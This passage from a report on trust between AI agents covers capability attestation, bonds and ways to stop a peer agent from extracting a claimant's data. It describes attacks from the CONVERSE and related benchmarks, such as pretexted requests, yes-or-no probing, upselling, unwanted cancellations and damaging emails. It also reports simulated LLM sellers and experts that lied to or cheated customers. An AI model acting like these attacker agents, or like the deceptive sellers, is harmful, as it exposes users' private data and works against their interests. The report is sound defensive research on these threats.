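Drift can also make an attestation out of date, so Mittal wants each claim to include its evidence, the agent's version and an expiry date. In the paper's example, an agent summarises contract clauses with a reliability of about 0.91 on a named benchmark, and lower reliability on texts longer than roughly 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The claim is valid for 30 days. Any version change immediately invalidates the earlier evidence.

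*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) enforces this for packaged skills, the sets of instructions and files that a company can add to its own agents. It ties the status "tested" to a hash of the files, so any modification invalidates it. This works well when the client holds the files, but the insurer can't hash software on Dent Check's servers and has to trust the firm to announce changes.

The insurer could instead keep testing, but this is slow. If one job in 20 is a hidden test, the insurer needs 1,000 jobs to collect 50 results. In the earlier example, that is a whole season's work, so a provider that switched to a cheaper model just after certification could sell poor estimates for most of a season before the insurer was sure. An expiry date limits the age of the evidence, but it doesn't stop a provider from changing its model the day after the test.

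### Bonds

A *bond* is money that the provider deposits and loses if its claim proves false. It raises the cost *c* in Mittal's condition directly. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested bonds in a simulated market where GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers:

1. A seller chooses the true quality of a product, the quality it advertises, and whether to back the advertisement with a bond.
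2. A buyer sees the advertisement, the seller's ratings and whether there is a bond. It learns the true quality after paying.
3. If the seller lied, the buyer can challenge a bonded claim for a fixed fee. It then receives the bond.

The seller's profit on a product is the price minus the cost of making it, and minus the bond if a challenge succeeds. Sellers advertised low-quality products as high-quality when ratings were the only check on them, but did so less when bonds were available.

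In this simulation, one purchase was enough to prove a lie. A claim of 95 per cent reliability is different, because an honest agent still gets one estimate in 20 wrong. The bond therefore has to depend on a series of results. Suppose a firm that claims 95 per cent deposits $10,000 and loses it if more than five of 50 randomly chosen estimates miss the final bill. From the table of test tasks, an unreliable firm would lose the bond 95.2 per cent of the time:

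Expected income from overclaiming: $20,000 − 0.952 × $10,000 = $10,480

Income from an honest claim: $12,000

The firm does better by being honest. A reliable firm would lose the bond 3.8 per cent of the time, at an average cost of $380, but would still earn far more by making its claim.

With ten estimates and one permitted miss, the unreliable firm would lose the bond only 62.4 per cent of the time. Under this weaker test, overclaiming would bring in $13,760, so the same bond would fail to deter it.

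Somebody also has to hold the money and settle disputes. The insurer knows the repair bills, but it shouldn't be the judge because it would gain from a successful challenge. A small honest firm may not have $10,000 to deposit, so large bonds could drive out some of the good providers they are meant to reward.

### Proof of the model or software in use

Two recent designs try to combine tests with evidence about what is running. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, extend the decentralised identifiers and credentials described earlier. Before signing a credential, an issuer makes four checks:

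1. It confirms who created the agent.
2. It sends the agent a fresh prompt and looks for a *watermark* in the reply, a statistical pattern that a model's supplier can build into its text and that others can detect.
3. It sends test queries to each tool that the agent is supposed to have.
4. It runs standard benchmarks and records the scores, with a link to the full report.

Later, a client can test whether the agent is ready to work. In the sample test, the agent has to summarise a new text, look up the date and compute a hash of the text within a time limit. For a long task, the client and the agent can also hash their records of the conversation and compare the hashes to check whether the agent has lost part of it.

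Xu and colleagues built a prototype and measured its cost and speed. Registering an identifier took 15.37 seconds and would have cost an estimated $0.88. A complete check took about 13.5 seconds, whether the system was checking one pair of agents or 50 pairs at once. With 50 pairs, it completed 3.25 checks per second, which is fast enough for hail claims. But the team did not report testing whether the system catches false claims. Its security proof assumes that issuers are honest, so the proof doesn't cover a bribed certifier.

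The checks also leave gaps. A watermark shows that a particular model wrote one reply, but the provider could forward the test prompt to the claimed model and use a cheaper one for everything else. The readiness test shows that an agent is online and can use simple tools, but an agent that can't price a dented roof could still pass it.

Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessIndex*, rely on hardware instead. Their design uses a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer that is meant to prevent even the machine's owner from changing a program as it runs. The hardware computes a hash of the loaded program and signs it with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. A new agent would go through these steps:

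1. Its creator selects *predicates*, rules that software can check, from a shared library and states what the agent should achieve.
2. The agent performs a sample task inside the protected environment.
3. Randomly chosen verifiers, who have each deposited money, compare the evidence with the predicates.
4. If enough of them agree, the system records the proof on a blockchain and marks the agent "verified".

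Random selection and deposits make it harder to bribe the verifiers, because a fraudster doesn't know in advance who will be selected. TessIndex also provides for expiry, renewal and withdrawal. However, it is only a design, and Goenka and colleagues leave performance measurements and tests against attacks, including fake capability claims, to future work.

Hardware attestation shows which code ran but doesn't show whether that code assesses damage competently. In TessIndex, the evidence of competence is a single sample task, checked against rules that the creator selected. If the rule for hail damage only required a price in dollars, an agent could earn the "verified" mark with an absurd estimate. Like other measurements of an agent's own machine, the signed hash doesn't identify a model that the agent calls on another company's servers.

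Hardware attestation is more useful when combined with a proper test. If a tester finds that software with a given hash gets 48 of 50 hail estimates right, and Dent Check's hardware later reports the same hash, the insurer has good evidence that the tested software is still in use. This would largely solve the problem of silent changes, provided the model itself runs inside the protected environment. Neither paper tests this combination.

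### Tasks that have no cheap check

All these remedies work only if somebody can recognise a right answer. Tomašev and colleagues rank tasks by how easily a client can verify the result. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but open-ended research needs expensive human review or a provider that the client already trusts. Hail damage estimates fall somewhere in between, because the repair bill shows what the shop charged, which may not be what the repair should have cost.

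Advice on whether to contest a liability claim is much harder to check, because the insurer never learns what would have happened if it had decided differently. Dishonest agents do well in markets where customers can't check the advice they get. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), simulated experts sold services to customers who couldn't judge whether they needed them. Unless they were instructed to care about others, the experts aimed to cheat when they could, and the customers' agents failed to discipline them.

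When there is no known answer to check an agent against, a common substitute is to ask several agents and take the majority answer. If three agents are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still right only 80 per cent of the time, and the insurer has paid for two extra agents without gaining any accuracy.

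It may be better to have another agent look for faults. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to find bugs instead of asking whether a solution was correct, the share of failed solutions that they confidently approved fell from 72 to 45 per cent, but that still lets through nearly half of the failures. Mittal accepts that a protocol may not be able to solve the lemons problem where nobody can build a credible test. For work that can't be credibly tested, the insurer should keep the decision with its own staff and treat an unfamiliar agent's answer as a suggestion.

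## How a peer obtains data it should not have

The claims agent has to share some data, because even a well-tested assessor can't price a repair without photographs and some facts about the car. The assessor can also pause the task and ask for more, as it did when it requested the claimant's medical history. A rule against sharing any customer data would make the job impossible, but if the claims agent shared whatever the job needs, the assessor would be making the decision, because it is the one that explains what the job needs.

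The best answer is often a summary. Suppose the assessor asks how fast the car was going. The claimant's recorded statement includes the speed, but it also covers where she was driving, who was with her and what she told the ambulance crew. Replying "about 30 miles an hour" discloses only what the assessor asked for. Attaching the statement also answers the question and is less work, but it discloses all the other details too.

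### Contextual integrity

Researchers mostly judge such cases by *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of the setting in which the person gave the information, so no fact is inherently private or public. For example, patients expect a doctor to send their test results to a specialist, but not to their employer.

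Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, describe a flow by five components. For the request to the insurer, they are:

- *Sender:* the claims agent
- *Subject:* the claimant
- *Recipient:* the assessment firm's agent
- *Information type:* medical history
- *Transmission principle:* the condition for sharing, here that the records serve to settle the injury claim

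Changing one component of an improper flow can make it proper. If the recipient were a doctor reviewing the injury for the insurer, the claims agent could send the same records. A filter that looks only for medical terms would treat both requests alike.

### A test with 864 attacks

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested how well an assistant protects its user while dealing with a service provider's agent. It covered travel planning, real estate and insurance, with four fictional users in each. The users had emails, calendars, bank transactions and medical records. The provider's agent made 611 attempts to extract private data and 253 to cause an unwanted action.

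1. The assistant receives the user's task, such as planning a home purchase, and a description of the data and tools it can use.
2. It looks up the user's details and asks the provider's agent for suitable options.
3. The provider's agent gives real help, but at some point it also asks for a particular private item and offers a reason.
4. The assistant completes the plan.
5. GPT-5, the judge for every model, checks whether private passages marked in advance appear in the assistant's messages. It also helps score how much of the plan the assistant completed and how well the chosen options suit the user.

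The private data fell into three classes. One email, from a woman to her partner about their first home, contains all of them:

| Class | Example | Proper response |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the task | Her father's job title and employer | Withhold |
| Related but private | A fertility appointment and plans for children | Withhold |
| Related and useful | The need for two or three bedrooms | Share as a summary |

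When a summary of some data was useful for the task, the attacker tried to get the details behind it. For example, an estate agent may need to know that a couple wants a guest room, but not that one partner's parents visit every month from Vancouver.

These are the results for travel planning, the only domain for which the study reports all seven models:

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Share of plan completed | Average rating of chosen options |
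|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.56% | 18.95% | 83.12% | 7.19 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.52% | 2.15% | 65.34% | 7.85 |
| o3-mini | 53.39% | 17.71% | 75.53% | 7.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 55.77% | 4.35% | 95.17% | 8.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.16% | 32.58% | 90.50% | 7.77 |
| Grok 3 | 67.97% | 42.86% | 99.11% | 8.53 |
| GPT-5 | 88.51% | 55.32% | 96.58% | 8.07 |

The last two columns come from the privacy runs. Across all three domains, privacy attacks succeeded about 64 per cent of the time and security attacks succeeded about 33 per cent of the time. These averages cover only four of the models: Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and o3-mini.

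Results by class of data are available only for Claude Sonnet 4.0:

| Class | Leaked in insurance | Leaked in real estate |
|---|---|---|
| Related and useful | 94.12% | 90.91% |
| Related but private | 83.18% | 77.78% |
| Unrelated | 57.69% | 71.67% |

The model leaked most where it should have shared a summary. Leakage also varied with the subject of the conversation. The model revealed medical data in 96 per cent of attacks in the insurance domain but in 50 per cent in real estate, where a question about health sounds out of place. The real-estate figure is based on few cases.

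### How the requests worked

In one of seven conversations that Gomaa and colleagues examined closely, a user called Emma wanted a climbing and diving holiday. The provider's agent recommended good places in Greece, then wrote that it needed her medical insurance number to get clearance from the activity companies, which it called "standard protocol". The assistant never asked which company required the number or looked for evidence that the rule existed.

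In another conversation, the agent asked what outdoor equipment Emma had bought recently, supposedly for a safety assessment. The assistant sent the purchase dates, prices and shop, although "She has her own climbing and diving gear" would have been enough.

Both requests came at the second or third exchange, after the provider's agent had already been useful. Seven conversations can't show how much each tactic contributed, but a larger study, *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), compared five tactics on a range of models. Yes-or-no questions worked best on average, and gradual questioning over several turns also worked well. Models resisted single direct requests more easily.

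Yes-or-no questions are effective because each answer can halve the number of possibilities, so ten answers can single out one of 1,024. An agent that would refuse to send a diagnosis might still confirm or deny one injury after another until the peer knew the diagnosis.

Company can matter as well. According to *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents that see others disclose private details become more likely to treat such details as shareable. A fraudster with several agents in the same shared conversation could exploit this. (A peer might also try to steal an agent's stored records of past tasks, which is a different kind of attack.)

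### Harmful actions in the same test

The security attacks used the same kind of conversation to make the assistant act against its user. About 61 per cent were *upselling*, which means steering the user towards things they didn't want or couldn't afford. Another 24 per cent were attempts to cancel existing plans or services, and the rest were attempts to send damaging emails in the user's name.

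In one case, the user asked for a review of their sports insurance and ways to improve it. The provider's agent recommended a new policy and said that cancelling the old cover would avoid paying twice. The assistant cancelled the sports cover and some extra medical cover without checking that the new policy included climbing and diving.

With GPT-5 as the assistant, email attacks succeeded 68 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the domain. Cancellation attacks succeeded 58 to 82 per cent of the time, and upselling attacks 48 to 66 per cent. Requests that sounded like part of the job succeeded more often than those that plainly conflicted with the user's wishes.

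Claude Sonnet 4.0's results show why a company should test for disclosure and harmful actions separately. Across all three domains, 10.66 per cent of security attacks on it succeeded, compared with 72.89 per cent of privacy attacks. This may be because a harmful action needs a separate step, such as cancelling a policy, at which the model can detect a conflict, while a disclosure can be one more sentence in a reply it has to write anyway.

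### Whether newer models still leak

Newer models have superseded all seven. The users and their data were simulated, Claude Sonnet 4.0 helped generate the attacks, and GPT-5 judged its own conversations along with the others. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about an agent that a company would use today.

Several studies in 2026 tested newer models against another agent, each in a different way:

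- Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-BENCH*, had agents of two owners work on a joint task, each with written rules about what to keep private. Neither agent was an attacker.
- Zheng and colleagues gave the agent a written privacy policy and had another model try to get round it, in 7,852 cases from ten fields, including medicine and insurance.
- Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, had agents represent a user in dealings such as a rent negotiation. A second model then tried to reconstruct the user's private facts from the agent's replies.
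- In *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), GPT-5.4 attacked personal agents with social engineering, meaning deception of the kind that human fraudsters use.

| Study | What it measured | Stronger models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Runs that broke a privacy rule, by the model that started the exchange | GPT-5.1: 26.0%; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 29.0% | Qwen3 32B: 30.5%; Llama 3.3 70B: 32.5% |
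| Zheng and colleagues | Protected facts disclosed | Leading models: under 1% | Weakest model: over 50% |
| Huang and colleagues | Exploitable facts disclosed, weighted by severity | Claude Opus 4.8: 11.3%; GPT-5.5: 19.3% | Three small open models: 37.0% to 57.7% |
| *Multimodal-SEA* | Attacks that succeeded | Claude Opus 5: 11.7%; Kimi K3: 14.3% | GLM 5.3 Flash: 34.8% |

Agents still leak data, as they did in 2025, but in all four studies the stronger models leaked less than the weaker ones, the reverse of the 2025 result. The very low figure in the second row needs some caution because those agents had a written policy to follow, whereas the 2025 assistants had to judge for themselves what was appropriate. The scoring also missed facts that agents paraphrased.

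Strong models also have different weak points. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), multi-turn attacks succeeded 8 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 10 per cent against GPT-5.4 and 17 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when the target was a secret from the current session, Opus revealed it in 30 of 60 attempts and Gemini in three. When the attacker claimed authority it did not have, Gemini failed in 26 of 60 attempts and Opus in none. Opus once refused a direct request for a password but later included the password in an explanation.

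Even the newest models disclose a lot when nobody is attacking them. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave single agents ordinary office tasks involving email, documents and calendars. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to update a hiring manager about a job candidate and included a sensitive background check. The agents completed 94 to 99 per cent of the tasks. The share of tasks in which they leaked protected data ranged from 32.5 per cent (Claude Opus 5) to 94.4 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash). A company should generally expect lower rates, because the researchers kept only tasks on which another model had already leaked data.

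When Claude Opus 5 attempted each task five times, it leaked data at least once on 46.0 per cent of tasks, up from 32.5 per cent with a single attempt. A peer that can pause a task several times, or that handles hundreds of claims, gets many chances to obtain data.

Strict rules can also cause problems. When GPT-5.1 started the exchange in Park and colleagues' test, the two agents finished the task and kept every privacy rule in only 54.3 per cent of runs. Sometimes an agent was too vague for its partner to continue. In a sample of failed tasks, 41 per cent failed because an agent invented a detail instead of saying it couldn't share the real one. For example, an insurer that told its agent only to protect the claimant might get an estimate based on a made-up speed.

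The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) found no benchmark that tracks data under one stated policy along the whole route the claimant's records would take, from a database through an agent's tools and memory to a peer agent.

### Does usefulness cause leakage?

In the 2025 travel results, models that completed more of the plan tended to leak more. The correlation is about 0.72, but with only seven models it could be due to chance. There are exceptions, such as Grok 3, which produced more complete and better-rated plans than GPT-5 but leaked about 20 percentage points less.

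A helpful model might leak data because it shares more of everything. A weak model might also leak little simply because it does less of the job. Claude Haiku 3.5 leaked little, but it completed only 65 per cent of the plan. A study has to measure how much necessary information an agent shares, as well as how much it leaks, to distinguish good judgement from a general tendency to share more or less.

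Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, did this with small open models in conversations between two agents:

| Model sharing the data | Necessary facts shared | Inappropriate facts shared | First figure divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 33.0% | 2.2% | 15 |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 27.8% | 1.8% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 0.8% | 31 |

With reasoning, Qwen shared more of both the data the task needed and the data it should have withheld, in about the same proportion, as the helpfulness explanation predicts. But Llama, a model of about the same size, was twice as selective. Sharma and colleagues found no model that shared much of the needed data while leaking little, and they conclude that the link between sharing and leaking is a structural feature of current systems.

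Experiments that change how one model behaves, while leaving its underlying abilities alone, point the other way. Ebead and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash play a person holding private information, such as a bank account number, and gave some of these characters memories of being trusting or sceptical. Each figure below is the number of conversations, out of 27, in which the character shared the information:

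| Situation | No added memories | Trusting | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the data and the asker has no relevant role | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Nobody needs the data, but the asker's job elsewhere involves such data | 2 | 24 | 3 |
| Someone needs the data, but not the asker | 16 | 17 | 12 |
| The asker needs the data and is entitled to it | 27 | 27 | 22 |

The same model can leak far more data when given a trusting character, without becoming more useful to people entitled to the data, since the ordinary characters already shared it with them every time. Scepticism reduced some leaks but also caused five wrongful refusals.

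Training can also reduce leakage without making a model less useful. Huang and colleagues trained small models with a reward equal to usefulness minus half the leakage. Llama 3.1 8B's leakage fell from 37.0 to 5.6 per cent, while its usefulness score rose from 58.1 to 62.8 per cent. In *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a second model checked what single agents were about to send. Leaks fell from 46.8 to 17.8 per cent of tasks, averaged over five models, and helpfulness hardly changed. A general instruction to respect privacy reduced leaks only to 43.0 per cent.

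Models can therefore leak less without becoming less useful. Most leakage seems to come from how a model decides what to share, which training and outside checks can improve. Usefulness and confidentiality will still conflict in some cases, where sharing a fact both helps and harms. In *SNEAK* (2026), models had to hint at a secret so that an ally could identify it and an opponent could not, and none did both consistently well.

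The effect of capability on leakage is less clear. Zheng and colleagues found that models with higher scores on difficult science questions also protected data better, with a correlation of 0.75 across 20 models. They note that these models may simply have had better safety training. A cleaner experiment, which none of these studies ran, would give more and less capable versions of one model the same privacy training, policy and requests, and would count necessary and protected facts separately.

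### What a car assessor needs to know

The request for the claimant's medical history resembles the third situation in the table of trusting and sceptical characters, because the insurer needs the records to settle an injury claim but the car assessor does not. Even the sceptical characters granted 12 of 27 such requests. If the assessment agent's developers first built it for injury claims, its request also partly resembles the second situation, in which the asker handles such data in other work.

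Injuries can say something about the force of a collision, so the claims agent can't dismiss every question that touches on them. But it can answer nearly all of them with facts about the car:

| What the assessor may need to know | What the claims agent can send | What it should withhold |
|---|---|---|
| How hard the impact was | Approximate speed, direction, whether the airbags inflated | The injury report |
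| Whether to replace seats and belts | Which seats had people in them | The occupants' names, ages and weights |
| Whether to look for hidden damage | "Front passenger injured", if the photographs leave real doubt | Diagnosis, scans and treatment |
| Whether the interior needs special cleaning | "Blood on the rear seat" | Whose blood it is, and any test results |
| Whether the car has special equipment | "Hand controls, left lever bent" | The medical reason for them |

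The injury itself might be useful only in the third row, and even there it is weak evidence, because the same collision can badly hurt one person and leave another unharmed. A summary can't always hide the underlying fact. In the last row, the assessor has to know about the hand controls to price their repair, and hand controls suggest a disability.

A car assessor never needs the claimant's medical history from before the collision, her medication, her mental health records or her doctor's name, even if the assessor calls the request "standard protocol". The claims agent also has to consider its answers together, since several individually harmless answers about the same passenger could reveal a diagnosis.

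Agents may be more likely to leak details that seem less sensitive than the medical file. The agents that Guo and colleagues tested were relatively careful with health data and leaked credit card details in 17.1 per cent of cases, but they leaked travel bookings in 76.5 per cent and personal preferences in 84.7 per cent. A claims agent might therefore refuse to send a scan but tell the assessor that the claimant needs her car back by Tuesday for a hospital appointment, when the assessor needs to know only the day.

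If the assessment agent insists that it can't finish without the medical records, the claims agent should stop and pass the request to a claims handler. The handler can ring the firm on a number the insurer already has and ask why a car repair requires medical records. The insurer can also block the claims agent's access to the medical file during repair jobs, so that it doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement.

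## Limiting what a peer can learn

A peer can't persuade an agent to disclose data that the agent doesn't have. If the claims agent receives only the photographs, the car's model and a rough speed, it can't reveal the claimant's diagnosis, however often the assessment agent asks.

An agent must be unable to fetch the data a company wants to withhold from it. A company can tell an agent which records to use for a task and still leave the others accessible. According to *GapLeak* (2026), an agent that lacks a fact it needs may search sources it has no authority to use, and a manipulated website can then get it to submit what it found.

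The repair job still requires some customer data, so the insurer also needs to control what enters the model's context and what leaves it.

### A separate context for each peer

The claims agent may deal with an assessor, a repair shop and the claimant's doctor. If it handles all three in one context window, the model can see the doctor's report when it answers the assessor's questions. Reid and colleagues point out that developers train most models to deal with one user at a time, so a model doesn't reliably keep track of which information belongs to whom. They cite a test in which models leaked private information in roughly 40 per cent of meeting-summary tasks, despite explicit privacy instructions.

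The insurer can instead separate the conversations:

1. Ordinary software opens a new context for each peer and task. It loads only the records needed for that job.
2. When a message arrives, the software checks the sender's identity and the task's identifier, then passes the message to the matching context.
3. The model's reply goes only to that peer. The software closes the context when the task ends.

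Keeping a separate context for each peer fails if the contexts share a memory. If the model saves a note about the claimant's injury while dealing with the doctor, it may retrieve the note while dealing with the assessor. Separation also can't stop two peers from comparing what they know, and one fraudster may run both.

### Placeholders for customer data

Often the model has to put a value in a message without needing to know what it is. For example, it can ask a courier to collect a damaged part from the claimant's home without reading the address. Reid and colleagues recommend placeholders for this:

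1. Software replaces the values in the customer's record with labels such as CUSTOMER_ID and CUSTOMER_ADDRESS. It keeps the real values where the model can't read them.
2. The model writes its message using the labels.
3. Before the message leaves, the software looks up which fields this recipient may have. The courier may have the address, but the assessor may not.
4. The software fills in the permitted values and sends the message.

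A prompt injection might cause the model to write CUSTOMER_ADDRESS in a message to the assessor, but the assessor would receive only the label. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) go further in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* and suggest that sensitive data such as payment details bypass the agent. The agent would send the customer to deal with the bank directly.

Placeholders work for values in known fields, but free text is much harder to protect. Suppose a claim note describes the claimant as "the only vet in the village, driving home from dialysis". The note identifies her and reveals an illness, even though it contains no name, address or date of birth. The photographs may also show her number plate or her house.

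### Filters on outgoing messages

A company can also run each message the model writes through a filter before sending it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that controlling access to data isn't enough, because an agent with a good reason to read a document may then reveal its contents in a summary or a negotiation. The filter receives the draft and the recipient's identity, and checks the text against the company's rules. It can then send the message, remove part of it, return it to the agent for rewriting or pass it to a person.

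In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), the agent has to request access before it shares a protected record, stating which record it wants to send, to whom, for what purpose and through which channel. A filter blocks protected data sent without approval. *ToolMinimize* (2026) similarly checks each tool call before the tool runs and cuts the data in it to the minimum. An agent looking up the price of a bumper would send the part number instead of the whole claim.

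Outgoing filters have trouble with short answers. If the assessor asks whether the claimant broke her wrist, the reply "yes" contains no medical term. The filter has to read the question as well to recognise the leak. But if the filter is a language model, an instruction hidden in the question could influence it.

### Firewalls on both sides of the agent

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by filtering what goes into the agent, using one filter for the user's data and another for the peer's messages.

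The *data abstraction firewall* sits between the agent and the user's records:

1. The agent requests some records.
2. A separate model receives the records and a set of rules for that kind of task. It never receives the peer's messages, or even the agent's request, so the peer can't influence it.
3. It removes some details and makes others less precise. A Paris street address becomes "Paris area", and medical appointments on 10 and 12 June become "not available" on those dates.
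4. The agent receives only this version.

The *language converter firewall* sits between the agent and the peer:

1. A model converts the peer's message into fields from a fixed list, such as dates, prices and star ratings.
2. Ordinary software deletes any field that isn't on the list and any value of the wrong type.
3. It replaces names with labels such as "hotel_1", and restores the real names in the agent's reply.

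In one example, a travel agent offered two hotels in Berlin and asked where the traveller worked, supposedly to get a corporate discount. The list had no field for questions about employers, so the traveller's assistant never received the question.

Claude Sonnet 4.0 wrote the rules and lists of fields from sample conversations with two of the four fictional users in each domain. The researchers then ran the 864 attacks of CONVERSE, the benchmark described earlier, which some of them had also created. These are the averages over travel, insurance and real estate, without and with the firewalls:

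| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Share of plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 72.89% → 16.77% | 10.66% → 4.19% | 96.28% → 99.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.91% → 10.18% | 23.87% → 1.02% | 82.81% → 92.93% |
| GPT-5 | 84.68% → 10.20% | 60.39% → 3.42% | 96.55% → 91.49% |

The last column comes from the privacy runs. With the firewalls, GPT-5 completed about five percentage points less of the plan, while the other two models completed more. The plans' average ratings rose slightly for all three, perhaps because the assistant had less irrelevant text to deal with.

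These scores miss one kind of harm because they don't measure whether the assistant's replies were true. In one published example, a user paid €95, €45 and €180 a month for three insurance policies, €320 in total. The firewall gave the total as €100–200, and the judge rated the assistant's reply nine out of ten. In another, a travel agent asked about prescriptions before a diving trip. The firewall removed the question, and the assistant replied that the user had no medical requirements affecting the activities, although the user took an antidepressant. The judge recorded only that nothing had leaked. If the insurer used such a firewall, it should instruct the claims agent to say when it can't share something, so that the model doesn't guess at the missing information.

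In tests with GPT-5 on travel planning, privacy attacks succeeded 88.51 per cent of the time with no firewall, 29.33 per cent with only the data filter, 20.67 per cent with only the message filter and 7.77 per cent with both. The message filter, which restricts what the peer can ask, therefore protected the data slightly better on its own than the data filter did.

The data filter builds on *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), in which a separate model selects the data that a task needs before the agent has any contact with the other side. Against a single manipulative question, a Gemini Ultra agent protected 45 per cent of the private data without this step and 97 per cent with it.

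AirGapAgent shares an item in full or withholds it, so it works less well in long conversations where the task needs only part of an item. When Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted it to CONVERSE's travel tasks, 67.3 per cent of privacy attacks on GPT-5 succeeded, compared with 5.5 per cent with their own firewalls. The comparison somewhat favoured the firewalls because it used the two users whose conversations had supplied the firewalls' rules, but for the other two users, still only 9.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against the firewalls.

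Most of the remaining leaks came from rules that allowed too much detail. The assistant would mention "rock climbing and scuba diving" when "high-risk adventure activities" was enough. In other cases, a permitted field such as claim history contained free text that included details nobody meant to share. The insurer would have the same problem with a "description of damage" field if its staff also used it to record injuries.

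The message filter also needs a task with a predictable vocabulary, such as a hail estimate rather than a dispute over who caused the collision.

### Facts pieced together over many requests

Making each field vague doesn't stop a peer from combining them. Suppose the assessor knows only that the claimant lives in a region with one million drivers. One driver in 1,000 has her model of car, one in 200 uses hand controls and one in five has a child seat. If these facts are independent, the expected number of matching drivers is:

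1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/200 × 1/5 = 1

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, address this with a running budget. The name stands for "minimum-necessary communication". For each message, an application prepares several possible disclosures, from a full explanation to a bare result. The system rejects those that don't give the recipient enough for its task, then chooses the one with the lowest estimated risk. The charge for a disclosure is the amount by which it raises the estimated risk of everything sent so far:

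charge = risk(earlier disclosures + new one) − risk(earlier disclosures)

A disclosure that doesn't raise the risk adds nothing to the total. If a disclosure would push the total over the budget, the system looks for a safer one, has a trusted program do the private calculation, asks the user or declines.

The researchers tested several budgets on 200 scenarios with each of three small open models. They measured leakage as how much more accurately an attacker could guess a private fact when it could read the agents' internal messages as well as the final result.

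| Budget | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain, in percentage points | Runs in which the system declined to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 | 24.6% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 | 4.7% |

A strict budget therefore reduces the number of completed tasks by about a quarter, and a very loose one brings no benefit. Agents that shared everything completed 37.3 per cent of tasks, and the attacker's gain was 32.6 points, so sharing more didn't help these small models.

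It did help in a harder test of 400 cases, many of which the agents couldn't solve without evidence from private data. Agents that shared everything completed 86.5 per cent of tasks but exposed forbidden information in 58.4 per cent of cases. Using MNC without a budget, they completed 68.4 per cent and exposed information in 4.2 per cent. With a budget and a trusted program to do the private calculations, they completed 80.4 per cent and exposed information in 1.6 per cent. For the insurer, such a program could read the medical file and tell the claims agent only whether the front passenger seat needs replacing.

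A budget counts only what the insurer has sent to one known recipient, not what that peer learned elsewhere or obtained under another name. Refusals can also reveal information, as Reid and colleagues note. If the claims agent answers "no" to questions about six injuries and declines to answer about a seventh, the assessor can guess that the claimant has the seventh, so the agent should decline to answer all seven questions.

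### Proving one fact from a signed document

Sometimes a peer asks for a whole document because it needs proof of one fact in it. Suppose the claimant's own AI assistant books the repair, and the shop wants proof that her policy is valid. A copy of the policy would also show her premium and her excess, the part of the bill she pays herself.

*Selective disclosure* lets the assistant prove one field of a signed document and hide the others. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, set out the method in an IETF Proposed Standard. The insurer, as issuer, starts by choosing a random number, called a *salt*, for each field. It then computes a hash from the salt, the field's name and its value. To keep the arithmetic short, this example leaves out the name, multiplies the salt by the value and takes the remainder after division by 997:

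| Field | Value | Salt | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of cover | 2027 | 61 | 19 |
| Excess, in dollars | 500 | 38 | 57 |
| Monthly premium, in dollars | 84 | 95 | 4 |

The rest of the procedure is:

1. The insurer signs the list of hashes (19, 57 and 4) together with the assistant's public key. It gives the assistant the signed list, the values and the salts.
2. The assistant sends the shop the signed list and reveals one field: last year of cover, 2027, salt 61.
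3. It also signs a fresh random number from the shop, to show that it hasn't merely copied the policy.
4. The shop checks both signatures. It then computes 61 × 2027 = 123,647, finds that the remainder after division by 997 is 19, and sees 19 on the signed list.

The shop now knows that the insurer signed a policy running into 2027, but it doesn't know the premium or the excess. Without salts, it could hash a few common excesses and see which one matched. With salts, the hash 57 could come from an excess of $250 with a salt of 76, $500 with 38 or $1,000 with 19. In this simplified version, the assistant could cheat by finding a salt that made 2030 hash to 19, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256.

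The insurer may have cancelled the policy since signing it, so the shop also needs a way to check for cancellation. The assistant chooses which fields to reveal and could hide one that excludes hail damage, so the shop has to know which fields to request. Selective disclosure gives no protection if the shop refuses to do business until it has seen every field.

### Selectively disclosed agent cards

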